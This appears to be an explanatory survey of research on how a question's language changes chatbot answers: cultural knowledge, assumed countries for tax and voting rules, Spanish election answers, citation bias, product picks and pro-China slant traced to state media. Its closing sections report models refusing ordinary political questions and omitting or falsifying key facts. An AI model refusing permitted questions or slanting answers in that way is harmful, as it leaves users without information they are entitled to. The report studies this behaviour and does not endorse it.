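None of these studies compared a person's own English with a machine translation of what the same person would have written in their native language. If answers get worse mainly because questions leave out details, a precise question machine-translated from Italian should work better than a vague one written in English. Reusens and colleagues published versions of their prompts in eight of the writers' native languages but analysed only the English ones. Someone could machine-translate the others into English and test whether they get more correct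 answers than the prompts written in English.

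## Questions with local answers: customs, voting, public services and products

Some questions have a different right answer in each place, such as what children eat at school, when a tax return is due, or whether people can vote by post. Much of what people write about these things is in the local language, so switching to English could lose information as well as gain it. The better language for questions about customs depends on the place. When asked about public services, the chatbot may also give the rules of the wrong country.

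### Everyday customs

In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as which snacks are common for preschool children. They adapted each question to 16 countries and regions and usually had five local people answer each version. A model's short answer counted as correct if it matched one of theirs.

The models averaged 79% on US customs in English but 12% on Ethiopian customs in Amharic. On questions about local customs, they did better in Spanish and Chinese than in English, but worse in Azerbaijani, Sundanese and Amharic. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, often answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a famous local dish, whatever the question was. It also answered some Azerbaijani questions in Turkish.

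*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) added 17 combinations of language and place to the test. It focuses on these because developers may have trained recent models on the old questions, which have been public since 2024. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores for the 13 new places with results in both languages. A negative language gap means that GPT-4.1 scored higher in the local language.

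| Place and language | Local language | English | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% | −12.4 |
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% | −11.2 |
| Saudi Arabia, Arabic | 61.4% | 54.4% | −7.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% | −6.4 |
| Taiwan, Mandarin | 63.4% | 57.4% | −6.0 |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2% | 57.0% | −3.2 |
| Philippines, Tagalog | 64.4% | 61.2% | −3.2 |
| Sweden, Swedish | 61.6% | 59.0% | −2.6 |
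| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% | 7.6 |
| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% | 8.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% | 8.8 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% | 12.2 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% | 19.0 |

The amount of text in a language explains part of this but not all of it, since Arabic helped with questions about Egypt and hurt with questions about Morocco. Irish is a special case, because people in Ireland mostly write about their daily lives in English. The result for Ecuador may be specific to GPT-4.1, since most of the other systems in the competition did better in Spanish, the top-ranked one by 11 points. The gaps of about three points could be due to chance.

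Strict marking may also have made answers in some local languages look worse than they were. The marking program compared words rather than meanings, and one team found that human markers rated its Persian answers 18 points higher than the program did. This kind of marking probably lowers scores more in languages whose words take many forms, such as Basque, than in English.

The local language also had a small advantage on facts that are little known abroad, such as details about a Swedish singer. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers of 31 languages wrote questions based on popular Wikipedia pages about local topics, and translators put the non-English questions into English. Averaged over the 30 non-English languages, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 6 points higher in the original language than in English, and GPT-4o about 3 points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored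 24 points higher, but chatbots often ignored the required answer format in English, which may explain much of that gap. One version of the open model Mixtral scored 5 points higher in English.

### Local knowledge and language skill

A model may have access to more local knowledge in the local language than in English and still score lower because it handles the language badly. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects with about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked multiple-choice questions in both English and the local language. Some were general questions, and others required local knowledge and came mostly from regional tests. The drop in a model's score on the general questions from English to the local language shows how much it loses through the language alone. If its score drops less on the local questions, or even rises, the local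 language probably gives it better access to local knowledge.

The two sets of questions may not be equally hard, so the researchers could not simply subtract percentages. They used a Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates the ability of whoever takes a test and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

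The table shows ability in the local language minus ability in English. The last column is the second figure minus the first.

| Language | General questions | Local questions | Local-knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −0.44 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| French | −0.37 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Telugu and Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |

If a model has a 50% chance of answering a local question correctly in English, these averages imply a chance of about 62% in Chinese but 43% in Telugu or Nepali. The local-knowledge advantage is about the same size in all three languages, but in Telugu and Nepali it isn't enough to make up for the model's weaker command of the language. For most of the 13 languages, models did better on the local questions in English or about equally well in both languages. Models from the United Arab Emirates, however, did much better on local questions in Arabic than in English,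 while the average model did slightly worse in Arabic.

The local-knowledge advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, but translation may account for part of it. The general questions were originally in English and the local ones in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the local ones, and both effects increase the estimated advantage. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

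Changing the language can't help much if the model has little knowledge of a culture in any language. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), six of eight models showed no significant change in cultural knowledge when asked in Igbo instead of English, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved. Five of the eight wrote significantly worse in Igbo.

The effect of prompt language also seems small for judgments about acceptable behavior. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 16 societies. Prompts in the local languages reduced the error by only 0.02 to 0.11 points on the survey's scale. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), models recognised cultural sensitivities about 47.5% of the time in both English and the local language. The local language did slightly better for Spain,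 France and Germany, and English did slightly better for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. Japanese prompts helped GPT-4.1 with facts about daily life, but they did not help models recognise sensitivities in Japan.

### When nobody names the country

People often ask about taxes or benefits without saying where they live. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested whether chatbots then infer the country from the language. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", in English and Mandarin Chinese, without naming a country. Four American and three Chinese models answered each prompt under three conditions: with no further instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer.

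A bilingual researcher read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's system each one described. A second person checked 150 of them and agreed on 83%. The table combines all seven models, and most of its figures are calculated from the published results for the American and Chinese groups.

| Instruction | Query language | US | China | Another country | Several countries or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
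| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 71.7% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
| Give only one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| Give only one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 43.3% |

All seven models assumed the question was about China more often in Chinese and about the US more often in English, whichever instruction they received. With no instruction, most English answers compared several countries or stayed general, which was less common in Chinese. Telling the models to give only one answer eliminated most such answers in English but had little effect in Chinese.

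Suppose a woman moves from Shanghai to Chicago and asks in Chinese when her tax return is due. A chatbot that assumes she is in China may tell her that she has until the end of June. The usual US deadline is in mid-April, so if she owes tax and relies on that answer, she may have to pay a penalty. The answer could be correct for China, and it wouldn't look wrong to someone who doesn't yet know the American rules. Asking in English would probably help her, because chatbots tend to assume that questions in English are about the United States.

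English would be less help to her brother in Berlin. If the audit's average rates applied to his question, a chatbot with no special instruction would describe the Chinese or American system in about 52% of its answers in Chinese and 27% of those in English. If he asked for only one answer, the figures would be 56% in Chinese and 75% in English. He would do better to say that he lives in Germany, in whichever language he prefers. The audit did not test this, but the errors it measured arose because the questions did not name a country.

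Real questions usually contain more clues than these prompts, such as a currency or the name of a form. The Chinese wording may also have pointed towards mainland China, because it used simplified characters and one prompt included *xíngzhèng fùyì*, the name of a procedure in Chinese law. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that differences in wording may have contributed and that they did not measure whether any user was misled. They also tested only two languages, so it is unclear what a chatbot would assume in Spanish or Arabic, which are official languages of many countries.

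### Voting in ten US states

Answers about local rules can be worse in one language even when the question names the place. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested this with questions about US elections. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading ones that suggested fraud or other problems. In June 2026, they put every question to six models in English and Spanish, with web search available, and collected 2,400 answers.

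The researchers first compiled full answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A language model compared each chatbot's answer with these, and then seven analysts classified it. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The key findings call this a decline of "16 percent", but it is 16 percentage points, or more than a fifth of the English figure. (One passage gives 14 points instead, without explaining the difference.)

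| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 points |

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 82% of the time in Spanish, more often than four of the other models did in English. A Spanish speaker who used one of those four would have gained more by switching to GPT-5.5 than by switching to English. The researchers asked each question only once, so small differences, such as GPT-5.5's seven-point gap, are uncertain.

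About 64% of the overall drop came from incomplete or ambiguous answers. The Spanish answers were no shorter than the English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, which election officials count after they confirm that the person may vote. Chinese answers about hip disease had a similar weakness, but when the question is about voting, someone who isn't told about a step can lose their vote. Outdated or wrong answers also increased, from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish.

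For the question about voting by mail, only 42% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. The English and Spanish versions of the question did not always match. In Michigan, only the English version also asked whether voters must request a ballot before every election. This can't explain the overall gap, but it may have affected some of the comparisons.

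Models got some rules wrong in both languages. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days in at least one answer, so even a voter who asked in English could miss the deadline.

On the leading questions, by contrast, the models rejected the false or misleading claim about 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. News organisations have checked many of these claims, so models can draw on a lot of material. A recent change to a state's procedures, however, may appear on only a few official pages.

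The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so chatbots may do better elsewhere. They tested five of the six models through the service for software developers rather than the public app, which may have extra safeguards for elections. The analysts could see the language of each answer, but they rechecked 300 answers to the questions with the largest differences between English and Spanish.

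Some voters can't avoid the gap by asking in English. In California, one in five eligible Latino voters speaks only Spanish, according to figures from the University of California, Los Angeles that Fortune (2024) reported.

### What web search adds

Web search can give a chatbot rules that changed after its training, but only if the chatbot uses it. In the election study, the models had probably not searched the web for the answers without citations. Only about a third of those answers were complete, and among the Spanish ones, fewer than one in ten were. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no citations.

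When a chatbot does search, the query language can affect both the pages it finds and how it uses them. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested how models use pages they are given. They started with English questions from an internet forum and English web pages that people had chosen as relevant. OpenAI's o3 wrote short reports from these pages, with a citation after each statement. The researchers kept 792 statements after other models confirmed that the cited pages supported them.

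They then gave six open models the same pages and an English statement, and checked whether each model chose the right page to cite. In each comparison, they translated only that page and left the others in English. The content stayed the same, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the page's language affected the choice. These are the results for three of the models:

| Language of the right page | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
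|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.6% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Spanish | 51.9% | 80.2% | 76.0% |
| Arabic | 47.6% | 78.4% | 67.3% |
| Swahili | 30.4% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

Every model was most accurate when the right page was in English. When the question was in another language, the models favored pages in that language. In a further test, they often cited irrelevant English pages.

Part of this may reflect difficulty in understanding rather than preference, because matching an English statement to an English page is easier than matching it to a Swahili one. The researchers also used machine translation, which may have made some pages less clear. They did not test leading commercial chatbots.

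A chatbot asked in English about a local permit may find the city's own page but not use it, either because it favors English pages or because it interprets them better. Asking in the local page's language should make the chatbot more likely to use that page. This helps only if good sources exist in that language, and they may not if few people publish in it or if a government controls what they publish.

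### Accounting software in four cities

A chatbot on a website can also use a person's internet connection to estimate their location. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, separated the effect of location from that of language. In August 2026, he asked ChatGPT for product recommendations in six languages through connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn. He did not log in, so ChatGPT could not use earlier conversations.

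The main test was a question about accounting software for freelancers, which Żatuchin asked six times for each combination of city and language. The table shows how many of the six answers named the most often recommended local product, and how many named a global one such as FreshBooks or QuickBooks.

| Connection | Query language | Named the top local product | Named a global product |
|---|---|---|---|
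| Berlin | German | 6 | 0 |
| Berlin | English | 3 | 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | 6 | 0 |
| Oslo | English | 1 | 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 | 0 |
| Istanbul | English | 0 | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 | 1 |
| Tallinn | Russian | 4 | 6 |
| Tallinn | English | 0 | 6 |

In Tallinn, two of the six English answers noted that the user was in Estonia and that Estonian tax and invoicing rules favored a local product. Both then recommended five global products and no Estonian one. ChatGPT therefore had the user's location but did not use it to choose products. The study did not assess which products were best. A global product may suit some freelancers, but they would need to check that it meets national tax rules.

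The language of the question made no such difference for project management software. In both English and the local language, ChatGPT named global products such as Asana and ClickUp and no domestic ones. Żatuchin had expected this because he thought the countries lacked strong local products, but Germany has several. He suggests that accounting software differs because national law regulates accounting. That is plausible, but two kinds of software are too few to establish it.

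Six answers per combination are enough to reveal a difference as large as six to none, but not a small one. ChatGPT's top recommendation often changed when the same question was repeated, so one answer is a poor guide to what it usually recommends. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how often chatbots mention its clients' brands, and he discloses that the findings are relevant to its business.

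The most encouraging result for migrants came from asking ChatGPT in Turkish through the Berlin connection. It answered in Turkish, but five of the six answers recommended the German product Lexware, and only one named Paraşüt, the leading Turkish product in the Istanbul answers. In Tallinn, the answers in Russian recommended Estonian products and no Russian ones. By contrast, the models in Wang and Suresh's audit usually had no information about the user's location and often inferred the country from the language. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who uses ChatGPT's website may therefore get German rules as well as products without switching languages, though no one has tested this with questions about taxes or benefits.

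## Questions about Chinese politics asked in Chinese and in English

The same chatbot tends to describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. This is probably because the Chinese government controls much of what people in China publish about it, which affects the Chinese text that chatbots learn from. A shortage of Chinese text can't explain the difference. By one count, the web has almost as many pages in Chinese as in English, and leading chatbots answer most health questions about equally well in both languages.

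### The same political questions in both languages

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) put political questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus in Chinese and English for *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a paper in Nature. The 828 questions covered the leaders, institutions and political systems of six countries, including China. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, the researchers translated each pair of answers into the same language with Google Translate. A language model then chose the answer that was more favorable to the leader, institution or country.

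The table shows the results from *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) for questions about China. If language made no difference, the share would be about 50%.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

GPT-4o judged the answers of both GPT models, including its own, and Claude 3 Opus did the same for the two Claude models, so the percentages for the two companies are not strictly comparable.

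Nine people also compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one in Chinese and one in English. When the questions were about China, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that the rate for other countries was no different from chance. GPT-3.5 was therefore not simply more positive in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about China, and with questions about Russia and North Korea, which Chinese state media generally treat as friendly countries.

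These percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much. If each Chinese answer differed only by one favourable sentence about economic growth, the share could still be close to 100%. The comparison also doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth, since English-language writing about China has its own biases.

The companies had largely retired these four models by the time the paper came out, so the researchers tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. A small gap between the languages does not show that a model is balanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable only 59% of the time because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. One called China's legal system "fundamentally fair and just". In *Cross-Model Audit*,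 which compared models with each other in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

For the newer models, the researchers left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. This removed almost a quarter of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, probably including some of the most sensitive ones.

### From state media to a chatbot's answers

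Waight and colleagues first checked whether state media appear in the text that developers use for training. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for wording that matched either news that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted for newspapers or text from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's study app. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached more than 20%.

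Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who excluded the known sites would still have kept most of the material.

The training text of commercial models is secret, and their developers might have filtered state media out of it. The researchers therefore gave the models the first half of each of 1,000 phrases typical of state media and 1,000 from ordinary Chinese web pages. The models completed 3% to 10% of the state-media phrases almost word for word, at least as often as the ordinary ones. This suggests that the models had seen such phrases in training, probably many times. Newer models completed more of the state-media phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, but they also received clearer instructions and were allowed longer answers, which may explain part of the increase.

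The researchers then tested whether training on Chinese state media can change a model's answers. They used Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media, and trained copies of it on different Chinese texts. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave more favourable answers than the original to questions in Chinese about China nearly 80% of the time. Other state media and general Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but the effect was smaller for other state media and smallest for web text.

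Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that a model, asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, said that it was. After further training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model replied, "China is a democratic country."

The extra training affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English, which matches the pattern in the commercial models. Among other languages, it most affected those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. This fits the experiments by Gaber and colleagues, in which models shared much more knowledge between languages when the languages' tokens had something in common.

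### Thirty-seven other countries

If media control affects chatbots through their training text, other countries should show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. This left out languages such as Spanish, where much of the text comes from other countries. China was not included, so these results are a separate test of the idea.

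*Cross-National Audit* asked roughly 135 political questions per country in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. In countries with the freest media, language made little difference, and in some the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. A repeat of the test with GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern.

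The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Some countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan, also have languages with little text online. A model that writes poor Turkmen may give vaguer answers, and a vague answer about an authoritarian government can look favourable next to a detailed one in English. Comparing countries whose languages have similar amounts of text online but whose media differ in freedom would help to separate the effect of press freedom from that of scarce text.

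### Whether the training text causes the difference

The most direct way to measure how much state media contributes to the gap between a model's Chinese and English answers would be for a developer to train two copies of a large model, one with state media in its training text and one with other Chinese text instead, and compare their gaps. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude. Waight and colleagues ran a small experiment in which they added state media to an already trained model. Text added at the end of training has more influence than text mixed in from the start, so their experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much it shifted those of commercial models.

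The effect of general Chinese web text is also hard to interpret. If the general sample was typical of CulturaX, about 105 of every 6,400 documents would have matched state media, and these may have contributed to the effect. But censorship also removes criticism from the web, and some Chinese writers sincerely support their government, so a model could learn a favourable view from ordinary pages that contain no scripted news.

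The answers may also differ because chatbots adjust them to the user's apparent country. Wang and Suresh found that chatbots often treat a question in Chinese as being about China when it names no country. A chatbot that treats a political question as coming from China might soften its answer to suit Chinese law or the presumed views of a Chinese user.

Chatbots sometimes apply other countries' speech laws. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, sent requests from Australia asking ten models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. The Board compared countries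 rather than languages, so its results don't explain the gap between Chinese and English answers. But they show that a government's restrictions can affect an American chatbot in ways other than through its training text.

Differences between companies probably don't explain the gap between answers in Chinese and in English. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin can affect its training text, languages and moderation rules all at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Waight and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing the same model's answers in both languages. Their studies make training text a likely cause of the gap, but they can't show how much of it comes from training text and how much from later adjustments.

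### Cultural tendencies in Chinese and English answers

The same model can also express different values and reason differently in Chinese and in English. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave a set of psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each test 100 times in each language on each model.

Some of the tests measured social orientation, or whether someone puts personal goals or the group first. Others measured cognitive style, which can be analytic (focused on individuals and formal logic) or holistic (focused on context). The researchers also asked for practical advice about advertising.

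| Task | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Choose two circles to represent a relationship | More overlap | Less overlap |
| Explain someone's behavior | More emphasis on the situation | More emphasis on personality |
| Judge a logical argument with an implausible conclusion | More likely to reject it | More likely to accept it |
| Estimate whether two children who fight will become lovers as adults | Higher probability | Lower probability |
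| Recommend an insurance slogan | More often the one about the family's future | More often the one about personal peace of mind |

*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two of the researchers described the effects as "medium to large by behavioral science standards". By a common convention, that means a difference of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations or more. The standard deviation here measures how much one model's answers vary when it repeats a test, whereas in a study of people it measures how much they differ from each other. A model's answers may vary very little, so a small change in them can produce a large effect size.

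Lu and colleagues also added the sentence "You are an average person born and living in China" to the English prompts. The English answers then became more group-oriented and holistic, much like the Chinese ones. People who want advice suited to customers in China can therefore describe those customers in English instead of switching to Chinese.

It is unclear whether current models still show these tendencies. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) tested eight newer models on similar tasks and found no overall effect of language. It used 30 to 60 items per task, compared with 4 to 12 in the original study. A few models gave different answers in the two languages on particular tasks. The largest difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, when a Qwen model rated the causes of people's behavior.

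However, Sun and Wang's experiments did not closely replicate the original ones. Lu and colleagues had not published their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote their own. One task replaced questions about loyalty to a group with questions about how likely a situation, such as a conflict between two people, was to improve. In the task about the causes of behavior, they told the models in both languages to answer as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this instruction may have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for.

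### Different values and missing facts

Neither insurance slogan is wrong, and the better choice depends on the customers. Similarly, a chatbot might advise someone to turn down a job far from their parents when asked in Chinese, and to take it when asked in English. Both answers could be reasonable if they gave the same facts about the pay and the parents' health. But if only one mentioned that the job was temporary, the other would have left out something the person needed to know.

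Even a difference in reasoning style can lead to an error when the question has a right answer. One argument Lu and colleagues used was that all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and therefore cigarettes are healthy. The first statement is false, but the conclusion follows from the two statements. A chatbot that denies that the conclusion follows is wrong in any language, although it could rightly add that cigarettes are harmful.

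On political questions, a more favourable answer may differ only in tone, or it may leave out an important fact. The 75.3% in the Nature study covers both, so it is not an error rate. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) measured missing and false information more directly. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics, many of them on censored subjects, to nine models from 2023 and 2025. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it did not give the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested.

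When asked in Chinese, the American models refused at most 2.8% of the questions, while the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36%. Between 6% and 10% of the American models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% to 22% of the Chinese models'.

Some of these answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Other answers left out important facts, which is harder to notice if the reader doesn't already know them. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, but it did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites.

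The Chinese models refused to answer far less often when asked about 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability can't explain most of their refusals. Pan and Xu think Chinese regulation, which requires companies to restrict political content, is probably an important cause, but their study could not prove this.

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. A DeepSeek user would therefore probably get more answers to questions about Chinese politics by switching to an American chatbot and continuing in Chinese than by asking DeepSeek in English.
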